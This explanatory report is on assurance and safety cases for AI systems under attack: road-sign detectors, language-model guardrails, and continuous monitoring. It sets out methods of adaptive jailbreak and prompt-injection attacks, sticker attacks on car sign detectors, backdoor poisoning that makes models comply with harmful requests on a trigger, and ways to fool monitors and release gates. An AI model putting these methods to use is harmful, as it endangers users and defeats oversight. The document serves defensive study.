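Suppose testers show a road sign detector *n* images, drawn independently from real driving, and it gets all of them right. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 0.05, as in the earlier calculation of flying hours, gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 images without a mistake, the testers can be 95% confident that the detector fails on fewer than about one image in 1,000.

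This bound is valid only if the trials are independent, the model stays the same after the test, and the test images have the same mix of situations as real use. These conditions are easy to violate. For example, 3,000 frames of one stop sign are hardly more informative than a few, and an attacker can change the mix of situations in real use.

Suppose a car's road-sign detector fails on one image in a million, because of a rare pattern of marks on the sign. Testers with 3,000 random images have a 99.7% chance of never seeing the pattern. But an attacker who discovers it can paint it on any sign, and any passing car that uses the detector may then miss that sign. The attacker's success depends on whether a harmful input exists and how hard it is to find, and random testing is a poor way to measure either.

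The formula also gives an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 works on a chatbot, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better because they learn from each refusal.

### When attacks outweigh accidents

In an invented example, a system fails by accident once in a million demands. Someone attacks it once in every 10,000 demands, and half of the attacks succeed. A million demands would then include 50 successful attacks and one accidental failure. If the engineers eliminated every accidental failure, total failures would fall only from 51 to 50. If they instead halved the success rate of attacks, the total would fall to 26.

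The conclusion depends heavily on the attack rate. Accidents would outnumber successful attacks by 200 to one if one demand in 100 million were an attack, but successful attacks would outnumber accidents by 5,000 to one if the rate were one in 100. A team would need to know which rate was closer to its own, and it cannot determine this from past records. A system may go for years without an attack until somebody publishes a method that works, or until the system controls something worth attacking. The rate also depends on the defence, since attackers tend to choose targets where they expect to succeed. Past records also omit any attacks that nobody noticed.

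Attackers' tools are also changing quickly. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them. Attackers with similar tools could look for the same flaws, so a count of attacks from a few years ago would be a poor guide to how many to expect in the next few years.

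### Stating the attacker

Nuclear security offers a way to avoid estimating the attack rate. Authorities define a design-basis threat, which describes potential attackers, including their weapons, skills and possible help from insiders. A site must be able to withstand those attackers, however rarely they come.

A safety case for an AI system can do the same. The claim that a sign detector is "robust" would become a claim that it finds stop signs despite any attacker within stated limits. For example:

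- Access: the attacker can reach the sign but cannot alter the car's software.
- Knowledge: the attacker owns the same model of car and knows how its detector works.
- Means: the attacker has a printer, stickers that cover up to a tenth of the sign, and a month's use of rented computers.
- Goal: the attacker wants the car to miss the sign.

Unlike an ordinary threat model, a design-basis threat specifies which attackers the system must withstand. This makes it possible to test the claim that the system withstands attack, but the developer can also make the claim easy to satisfy by choosing a weak attacker. Someone other than the developer should therefore approve the choice.

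In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers who have the whole language model, attackers who can see the probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs, and attackers who can see only its answers. They assume that all three have plenty of computing power. They would not regard a defence as secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of ordinary AI chips could overcome it in 24 hours.

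Some attackers will be stronger than the design-basis threat, so the team has to decide what happens when one succeeds. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) warns that "it will never be possible to assure complete security against adversaries". It advises designers to ask how a sudden rise in the model's error rate would affect the whole system, and how anyone would notice, since they can't rely on the model to detect this itself. Conventional components can limit the damage, but they may also make the model less useful.

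Once the team has specified which attacker the model must withstand, it can look for evidence. In *AI Security Assurance*, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) list threat modelling, security testing, audits and checks against security requirements, and propose using the results to assign a level of assurance from basic to high. They call the framework conceptual and have yet to validate it. The methods they list also provide different kinds of evidence. An audit, for example, may show that a company follows its own rules without showing whether those rules stop an attack.

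### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The most direct evidence comes from asking skilled people to break the system. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues thought this was because researchers usually reused a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a standard attack program with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence.

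*The Attacker Moves Second* reports tests of 12 defences. For each one, the researchers chose the kind of attack most likely to defeat it and kept adjusting the attack in response to the results. They used several automated methods and held an online competition with more than 500 participants. None of the defences withstood the attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

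Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, alter the prompt to keep the model focused on the user's request. Attacks from a standard set had a success rate as low as 1%, but an automated search that adapted to the defence raised the rate above 95% for both. People in the competition also found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. A safety case that cited the 1% figure would be reporting a real measurement, but only of attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

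Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences, so their figures cannot be used to rank the defences. They also aimed to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A defence that fails against a well-equipped team may still stop a casual attacker, and a safety case could claim this if such an attacker were its design-basis threat. The results are nonetheless a strong reason to distrust any claim that rests on a fixed list of attacks.

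If a team of testers attacks a model for a month and fails, that is evidence that similar people with similar access would probably fail in a month too. It is weaker evidence about next year's attackers, who will have better tools and may have read about the defence. In image recognition research, for example, variations of simple, known attacks repeatedly broke defences that leading conferences had accepted.

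The safety case should record who the testers were, what they knew about the defence, how long they tried and how much computing power they used. A developer can also check the testers by secretly giving them a version with a known weakness. If they don't find that weakness, their failure to break the real version is poor evidence that it can withstand attack.

### Road signs and commercial cars

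A test of a model alone can also overstate how well an attack would work against the whole product. Researchers have published several printed patterns that stop a model from recognising a road sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such patterns work on cars that people can buy.

The researchers reproduced three published attacks and prepared each with two publicly available models, because they could not inspect the cars' software. They then drove four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years towards altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, giving five pairings of car and sign type. With six versions of the attacks, that made 30 combinations, and the researchers tried each three times.

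The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% for attacks transferred from one model to another in the original papers.

Neither figure belongs in a safety case as the chance that an attack will succeed. The average of 6.67% would apply to an attacker who picked a car, a sign and an attack at random. An attacker who knew the results would choose one of the two combinations that always worked, so the relevant figure for the maker of that car is 100%.

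Three failed attempts are also weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. The true success rate could still be as high as 63%, by the exact version of the formula for failure-free tests. Wang and colleagues tested at 5 miles per hour in bright sunshine, for safety and consistency. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30 miles per hour, so it has far more chances to recognise the sign. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. But the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

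Wang and colleagues suggest that one major reason for the low success rate is that many cars remember signs. In three of the four cars, a sign shown for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car had passed the sign's location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool it whenever it might recognise the sign. Accounting for this memory, Wang and colleagues calculate that some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% would succeed at most 6.6% of the time, even if the attacker knew everything about the model.

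Memory cannot explain the whole pattern. The car that two attacks fooled had a memory for stop signs, while the other car that recognised stop signs had none and resisted all six versions. Memory also helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because the car will remember the false sign after being fooled once.

For the safety case, the team should therefore test the whole car against both attacks. The AMLAS example requires a detector to find the sign in 95% of frames and allows false reports in 1% of frames. For a car that stores every detection, the 95% requirement would be too strict, because the car needs to detect a real sign only once. The 1% allowance would be far too generous, because the car would store each false report as well.

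### Certificates for small changes

Even the best testers try only some of the possible attacks. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter a model's answer for a given input, so it covers attacks that nobody has thought of.

A common way to get such a guarantee for an image classifier is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and classifies all of them. The most common answer wins. A small deliberate change to the image cannot shift the vote much, because the random noise mostly drowns it out. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the winning answer cannot change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than

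*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and *p*B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If *σ* is 0.5, *p*A is 0.99 and *p*B is 0.01, then Φ⁻¹ gives 2.33 and −2.33, and *R* is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

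The figure of 1.16 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values in the image, if each value runs from 0 to 1. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With a total change of 1.16, an attacker who changed all of them equally could change each by only 0.003, which is too little to see and less than one step on the 256-step scale that most image files use.

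A sticker that covered 1% of the image and changed each value there by 0.5 would make a change of size about 19, or 17 times the certified radius. The certificate therefore gives no protection against the stickers in the design-basis threat above. The 2019 paper also proves that the probabilities alone can't justify a guarantee for any larger region containing this one. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions that certify regions of other shapes, as well as research that found limits to the method.

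Nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it by sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes a standard set-up in which the system classifies 100,000 noisy copies of each image and works out a lower bound on *p*A. The system abstains unless the bound is above one half. The chance of issuing a false certificate is 0.1%. The reasoning is much like that behind the 3/*n* bound. Sampling works here, even against an attacker, because the defender chooses the noise.

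This kind of certification also takes a lot of computation. A car that certified 30 frames a second would have to run its model three million times a second. Certifying a set of test images in advance would take less but, like the proofs about fog, would not cover the images the car encounters on the road.

The guarantee also covers only whether the answer changes, not whether it is correct. If the classifier mistakes an unaltered stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate for that image guarantees that it will make the same mistake when the image is slightly altered. For language models, even defining a small change is hard, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

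### Where the training data came from

An attacker who can tamper with the training data may not need to find a weakness in the finished model. The network described earlier, which ignores any stop sign with a yellow square on it, has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In a language model, the trigger might be a particular phrase.

Until recently, researchers measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the data, large models would be hard to attack, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that the amount of poison needed grows with the dataset in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the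 numbers a model learns in training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to try to make each model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked in models of every size tested when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of that text, the attacker would have had to supply about 600 times as much poisoned text.

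Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They aimed to make the model comply with any harmful request that contained the trigger. The attack's success again depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their percentage of the training data, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the models still refused, and they did about as well on standard tests as models trained without poisoned data.

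The experiment does not show that somebody could poison a commercial model in this way. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage would survive the later stages of training, and earlier studies were inconclusive. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and an attacker might need more documents for something subtler. The largest model tested was also small by 2026 standards.

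Even so, the result undermines the claim that a model is safe from poisoning because no outsider supplied more than 0.01% of its training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.01% is 26 million tokens, or word fragments, and the 250 poisoned documents contained only about 420,000.

Inspecting the training data at random is no better. If the average training document were as long as a poisoned one, the dataset would have about 155 million documents. A team that read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing one of the 250 poisoned documents. By the 3/*n* rule, it would have to read nearly two million for a 95% chance.

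Developers therefore need records of data provenance, showing where the data came from, who could have changed them and what happened to them afterwards. NCSC's principles include checking suppliers and documenting how each dataset and model was created and handled. With a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a team can show that it trained on the same data it collected. This would reveal any changes an employee made to the sign images after the labellers had finished.

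A provenance record would not catch somebody who had altered a public web page before the developer copied it. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Provenance is therefore most convincing for a modest dataset from known sources, such as 100,000 road sign images that a carmaker took itself. For a language model trained on much of the public web, complete records may only confirm that strangers wrote most of the training text.

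Defenders have one advantage, which is that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first. The developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model with methods the attacker may not have foreseen.

### Proofs about the surrounding code

A model runs inside ordinary software, which opens image files, checks signatures and passes commands to the brakes. That software may be easier to attack than the model. But engineers can get a machine-checked proof about how the software handles every possible input, which nobody has for a large neural network.

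Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work began with existing tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a library to see whether any make it crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement about all inputs. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof-checking program Rocq verified them.

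EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude also found and patched bugs.

There are more than 10^240 possible 100-byte inputs, so no test could try a meaningful fraction of them. The proofs cover them all, including any an attacker would choose, so for this property it no longer matters how often attacks occur or how skilled the attacker is at finding inputs.

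The proofs cover a narrow property, and they apply only to programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. A car with a different processor would need new proofs. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers or contain malicious code. If a carmaker used a proven library to open camera images, an attacker could not crash it with a malformed file under the stated conditions, but could still fool the AI model with a sticker.

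Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. They have an interest in saying this because they work for Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in such work. But their claim fits Bloomfield and Rushby's view that aircraft accidents come from faulty requirements.

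Proofs that take little effort are particularly useful for the simple guards and controllers that surround a model. In the chemical plant example, the valve controller must not cut the cooling while catalyst is flowing. Engineers could specify this rule exactly and try to prove that the controller follows it whatever command the AI agent sends. The proof would hold even if an attacker had taken complete control of the agent. It would still depend on the sensor that measures catalyst flow, which would need separate protection.

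This does not help much with a self-driving car whose guard relies on learned perception, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

### An assurance case for language models

*Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might put evidence about attacks into a structured argument. It gives two example cases in GSN, one for a language model that works with code and one for a model that works with ordinary text.

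They assume that the developer of the application bought the model from somebody else and cannot see inside it. The developer therefore relies on guardrails in five layers:

1. The user interface can require a login or limit the length of a message.
2. Input filters can block suspicious messages before they reach the model.
3. The model can refuse, if its own developer has trained it to do so.
4. Output filters can block harmful answers.
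5. Safeguards after delivery can limit the harm, for instance by running generated code in an isolated environment.

A sixth layer oversees the others. It includes the assurance case, as well as collecting reports of successful attacks and updating the guardrails. The case's counter-claims serve as defeaters. One is that an attacker could exploit complex situations that the guardrails don't fully cover.

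Momcilovic and colleagues define an attack more broadly than most security engineers would. They include any input that may lead to output the developers did not intend, even if the user meant no harm, because motives are often unclear. This definition makes incidents easier to collect, but it groups accidental cases with deliberate ones, which require different evidence. Testing on ordinary use can bound how often innocent users cause unintended output, as in the calculation with 3,000 images, but it cannot support a claim about people who are trying to cause it.

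The claims in the two cases differ greatly in how much evidence could support them:

| Claim | Suitable evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The system is robust to adversarial attack | None, until the developer states the attacker | Too broad to test as it stands |
| Translated code still does what the original did | Tests of each translation, or a machine-checked proof | Good support for each program checked |
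| The system detects common security flaws in translated code | Tests with known flaws | Support for those flaws only |
| The system resists jailbreaks that people write | Attempts by skilled people who know the defence | Support for attackers with similar skill, access and time |
| Filters stop automatically generated attacks | Automated attacks that adapt to those filters | Support up to the computing power used |

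The claim about translated code is the easiest to support, because the developer can check the result before anybody uses it. If a model translates a program from Python to C, tests can compare the two programs regardless of whether an attacker influenced the model. But tests could miss malicious code that runs only on a certain date. A proof that the two programs always behave the same way would rule out such code.

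The claims about ordinary text are much weaker and rely on looking for common patterns in attacks. One filter blocks messages to which a language model assigns a low probability, and another rewords messages before the model reads them. A developer could show that these filters stop a list of known attacks, but the work by Nasr and colleagues is a strong reason not to infer that they would stop an attacker who had studied them. People succeeded in every scenario of their competition, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

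Having five layers of defence is not reliable evidence that a system withstands attack, because the layers, like a car's sensors, may not fail independently. Two filters built on similar models may miss the same message, and an attacker can look for a message that passes all five layers. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately, so their results don't show how much combining defences would help. To find out, the developer would have to test the complete system against attackers who know about every layer.

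Momcilovic and colleagues assume that some attacks will get past the guardrails, and judge an assurance case by how well the system deals with them. This assumption fits the evidence and suggests a more defensible top claim. The developer of a coding assistant, for example, might claim that skilled testers with ordinary user access failed to obtain certain dangerous outputs in a month, and that the assistant cannot delete files outside one folder whatever output it produces. Adaptive testing could support the first part, and a proof about the software that controls file access could support the second, even if an attacker defeated every filter.

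The developer would also have to show that the assistant remained useful, because a system that refused every request would resist every attack. Momcilovic and colleagues leave open whether refusing a legitimate request counts as an incident. For an assistant that helps nurses check drug doses, such a refusal could be a hazard, so the safety case would need to limit these refusals as well as successful attacks. Momcilovic and colleagues also restrict their cases to models that receive no further training, since new training would require new evidence about how well the guardrails work.

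## How can an assurance case stay valid after deployment?

An assurance case describes a system at the time its engineers tested it. Most developers later update their models, and a case can become false even if they don't.

For a self-driving car with a road sign detector, at least four things can change:

- The model: the manufacturer sends out a new version.
- The data: a city installs electronic signs, so camera images no longer resemble the training images.
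- The surroundings: a garage fits a different windscreen, or the owner moves to the mountains.
- The attackers: somebody publishes a sticker pattern that fools the detector.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends linking each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence holds. Engineers could then see which claims a change affects.

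People can also use up a safety margin without noticing. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes an aircraft that taxis by itself, with a neural network estimating its position from camera images. The operator might let it stray farther from the centreline to get more aircraft through. If no accident follows, people come to regard the looser limit as safe, although the risk has risen. Denney and Pai compare this effect, called practical drift, to keeping up with traffic that exceeds the speed limit.

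### Why security claims expire

Practical drift requires somebody to change how they use the system, but a security claim can become false when only the attackers have changed.

In October 2026, an AI research system found four flaws in EPICS, software that controls particle accelerators and other large experiments. The flaws were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old, and an attacker could reach all of them without logging in. The search took less than four hours, according to Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in The IT Nerd's *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (2026). Laboratories often leave such software unchanged for years, because rebuilding a control system means stopping the experiments. If a laboratory had claimed in 2020 that skilled attackers could not find a way in within a month, the claim might have been true then and false in 2026, even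 though the software had not changed.

News of a flaw also helps attackers. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, and could have found it long before the public patch. A patch reveals even more, because anyone can compare the old and new code. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports on a tool that automates this work. A claim that a system withstands attack should therefore include the date of the tests and what news would make the team repeat them.

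Certification does not necessarily keep security claims current. *sec-certs* (2023) examined 25 updates to products that were certified under Common Criteria and later found to have vulnerabilities. One update, released three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. Because all of these products had known vulnerabilities, the sample does not show how common such delays are.

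### Patch now or test first?

Suppose a carmaker learns of a security flaw in the software library its cars use to open camera images. The library's developers have published a patch, but the carmaker needs six weeks to repeat its safety tests. It can install the patch untested or leave the cars exposed until the tests are complete.

In this invented example, each week without the patch brings a 0.5% chance of a successful attack, and the untested patch has a 1% chance of adding an equally serious fault. The chance of at least one successful attack in six weeks is 1 − 0.995⁶, or about 3%, so patching at once is safer. If the weekly chance is only 0.1%, the chance over six weeks is about 0.6%, and waiting is safer.

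| Weekly chance of attack | Risk from waiting six weeks | Risk from patching at once | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.0% | 1% | Patch |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 1% | Wait |

The two risks are equal at a weekly chance of about 0.17%. The team therefore only needs to know whether the actual chance is above or below that, but attack rates are hard to estimate even roughly. Faster testing would also change the answer. At 0.5% a week, waiting would be safer if the tests took less than two weeks.

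The calculation assumes that the tests find every fault in the patch. If they find only half, a 0.5% risk remains after testing. Waiting then carries a total risk of about 1.1% even at the lower attack rate, and patching at once becomes slightly safer.

It also assumes that the weekly chance stays constant, which is unlikely once attackers can study the patch. If the chance started at 0.1% and doubled every week, the total chance over six weeks would be about 6%.

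A real team would also have to ask whether the two outcomes are equally bad, because an attacker might hijack one car, while a faulty patch could reach the whole fleet overnight. Nurse (2025), in *To Patch or Not to Patch*, gives examples of both kinds of mistake. A defective patch from the security company CrowdStrike caused widespread outages. The 2017 WannaCry attack left at least 45 British hospital groups without the use of their IT systems, and government auditors found that basic measures such as patching could have prevented it or reduced its effects.

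A carmaker may have other options, such as switching off the affected feature, if the car is safe without it, or patching a few hundred cars first and watching for problems. When flaws in the web programming language PHP became known in October 2026, some operators took their sites offline, as EconoTimes reported in *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders' Patch Window* (2026).

Six weeks is a long time by office IT standards. Nurse cites Australian guidance that organisations facing advanced threats should patch internet-facing services within two weeks, or within 48 hours if an exploit exists. US officials have considered cutting the deadline for federal agencies from an average of three weeks to three days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"*. Delays also have causes other than testing. *Why, How and Where of Delays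 in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) analysed 132 delayed tasks at two healthcare organisations and found technological, human and organisational causes.

### Linking claims to live evidence

The carmaker would have an easier choice if it knew which tests the patch affected and could repeat only those. Making this possible is one aim of continuous assurance, also called dynamic assurance, in which engineers connect the claims in an assurance case to data from the running system. When the data contradict a claim, the team treats the claim as unsupported until somebody has investigated.

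Engineers usually connect an assurance case to operating data through safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a claim in the case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires them. Crossing an SPI's threshold is a sign that part of the argument may be wrong, unlike a runtime guard, which intervenes during a journey.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives the example of automated trucks that drive between depots but must not operate in heavy snow. The safety case claims, among other things, that a truck correctly recognises snowfall, and the indicator for this claim could be the share of snowfalls it misses. If this share passes the threshold, the engineers look for the cause. They may decide that they based the threshold on a wrong assumption and adjust it. Or they may have to restrict where the trucks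 drive, or change the sensors, and then revise the argument to match. Adjusting the threshold is the easiest response, so a company that does it repeatedly could introduce practical drift into the system that is supposed to detect it.

Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as crashes. Leading indicators, such as unexpected emergency stops, are meant to give warning before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. Lagging indicators also take a long time to show whether a rare event is within its limit. Denney and Pai use the example of a limit of one aircraft leaving the side of the runway per million taxi operations. By the 3/*n* rule, it takes three million operations without such an event to be 95% confident that the true rate is below that limit.

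The most useful leading indicators of attacks may come from outside the vehicle, such as a newly published exploit for one of its software libraries. The security team would have to pass this on, and SSAF is designed to organise such exchanges.

A crossed threshold means that the claim has failed, but a claim can also fail while every indicator looks normal. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes further indicators to check whether the existing ones are working. One tracks accidents that no lower-level SPI predicted. Another tracks new violations that arrive before engineers have finished analysing earlier ones of the same kind, a sign that the team can't keep up. The company might then have to slow its vehicles, keep them out of some areas or take the whole fleet off the road.

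### Two prototypes

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for a system's whole life and implements the part that engineers use before deployment. The example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store. It slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops at a higher one. Engineers model the robot in PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events such as entering a forbidden zone. Whenever they change the list of properties to check, a plug-in runs PRISM again and rewrites the GSN diagram with the new results.

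Abeywickrama and colleagues leave building the runtime part to future work. In it, a monitor would reopen a claim if sensor data contradicted an assumption or if confidence in the claim fell below a limit such as 0.95. After a change to the robot, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and decide what to recheck according to cost and importance for safety. The prototype shows that a diagram can be updated to match a model of a robot, which is much easier than updating it to match a real robot.

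*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Xiaofei Zhao, 2026) focuses on the decision to release. Each piece of evidence becomes a machine-readable record of what was measured, the result, and the exact version of the model or data it applies to. An automated gate compares the records with the developer's safety policy and blocks any release that breaks it. If one component changes, the software rechecks only the claims that depend on that component.

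The demonstration uses a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The developer adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate to 8,000 that are 95% accurate, and the software records an accuracy of 92% for the new collection. After release, a monitor checks samples of 1,000 answers. The share with factual errors rises from 2% to 5%. This is above the policy's 3% limit, so the engineers get an alert. It is also above 4%, so the chatbot automatically reverts to its previous version.

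The averaging step can make the evidence misleading during an attack. If an attacker falsified 50 of the 10,000 documents, accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point, but those 50 could be all the documents about one drug's maximum dose. Zhao presents the case study as a proof of concept, and its figures illustrate the method but don't measure how well it works in service.

Other research has similar gaps. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies and found many prototypes but few long trials in real use. One study closer to practice describes Assess-AI, a registry that compares the output of medical imaging software with radiologists' reports from several healthcare facilities. A language model extracts the diagnoses from those reports, so some of the reference diagnoses may be wrong. Buysse, Tloul and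 colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, say that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce".

### Attacks on the evidence

A continuous assurance case can be worse than a traditional one if an attacker controls what it reports, because people will trust it to be up to date. Neither prototype's evaluation included an attempt to corrupt the monitoring or the evidence. Ratiu and colleagues looked for weaknesses in their argument for SPIs but chose not to challenge the claim that data collection is dependable, because they thought it less uncertain than the other claims. That may be fair for accidental data loss, but dependable collection is much less safe to assume when an attacker would benefit from a normal-looking dashboard.

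In Zhao's sample record, a cryptographic fingerprint identifies the model, but the record gives only a storage address for the test log. Someone with access to the storage could replace the log without changing the fingerprint. Some systems in the review by Nirujan and colleagues fingerprint the data, code, settings and model together and store the result in a ledger, which makes later changes detectable. As with training data, this does not help if the record was already false when it was stored. If an attacker makes the nuclear robot's radiation sensor read too low, the robot will sign and store the false readings.

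An attacker may not have to break in to distort the results of Zhao's monitor, because it samples the questions that users ask, and anyone can be a user. Suppose the chatbot normally gets 2% of answers wrong, and an attacker asks questions that it gets wrong half the time. Once these questions make up a little over 4% of the total, the measured error rate will tend to exceed 4% and trigger the return to the previous version, which may have a known security flaw. An attacker could also hide a real decline by asking easy questions. If the chatbot gets 5% of genuine users' questions wrong, the measured rate will drop below 3% once easy questions make up just over 40% of the total.

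Attackers can also target the release gate. Some gates in the review block any update whose evidence is missing. This rule is usually sensible, but it lets an attacker block a security patch by disabling the test server. The developer needs an emergency procedure for such cases, with a named person who can approve a release, and has to protect that procedure too.

As a precaution, the monitor can have its own sensor, like a guard, and its own signing key. If the monitor stops reporting, the team should reopen the claims that depend on it. The team can also introduce a known fault without warning to see whether the right claim reopens. If a language model does the checking, it needs testing too. Nirujan and colleagues cite work in which such a model's judgements changed when the same material was reordered.

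### Does automation produce more paperwork?

Engineers already complain of "paper safety", and computers can produce documents much faster than people can. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* warns that accumulating documents does not produce a valid argument, and that teams who collect evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. The nuclear robot's diagram shows this danger because the plug-in creates one goal for each property that PRISM checked and attaches the result, without any argument that these are the properties that matter. Alerts can also become a formality. Nirujan and colleagues report that repeated alerts with no clear action attached lead some teams to ignore their monitors or switch them off.

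Supporters can reply that safety cases maintained by hand also go out of date. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found manual maintenance costly and error-prone. They would automate the low-impact claims and keep people for the high-stakes ones. Zhao suggests that where numbers are not enough, the gate should also require a signed review by an expert.

This is a good answer if the experts have time to think and the authority to refuse. Software can detect that a number has crossed a threshold, but somebody still has to judge whether it was the right number to watch. A company could check whether its process improves safety by looking at what happened after it reopened claims. If it reopened 40 claims in a year and never delayed a release, restricted a product or changed a design, the process probably made little difference.

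## What do standards and regulators require?

A company can ignore its own safety case unless a customer, an insurer or the law gives it a reason not to. Legal requirements depend on what the company makes and where it sells it. It helps to compare the rules by asking whether the manufacturer must analyse hazards that come from learned behaviour, whether it must analyse attacks, and who must connect the two analyses.

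Most of the detail is in standards, which are written by expert committees and are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. European product law gives companies a strong incentive to follow them. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock et al., 2025) explains that the laws set only general requirements. If a manufacturer follows a "harmonised" standard, its product is presumed to meet the matching part of the law. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to show compliance some other way.

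### A tampered stop sign

Suppose somebody puts a sticker on a stop sign, and a self-driving car enters the junction because its detector misses the sign. Which standard applies depends on why the car missed it:

| Why the car missed the sign | Where engineers would deal with it |
|---|---|
| The camera's electronics failed | ISO 26262 |
| The sign had faded | ISO 21448 |
| An intruder changed the camera data inside the car | ISO/SAE 21434 |
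| An attacker put a sticker on the sign | Unclear |

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. In the sticker case, the camera, processor and software all worked as specified, so there was no malfunction to analyse.

ISO 21448 covers functions that are not good enough even when nothing is broken. A typical example is a detector that misses unusual signs. Engineers using the standard would look for conditions that trigger the error, such as fading, snow or graffiti. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it could cover a mark left on a sign by a vandal but not the same mark made by an attacker.

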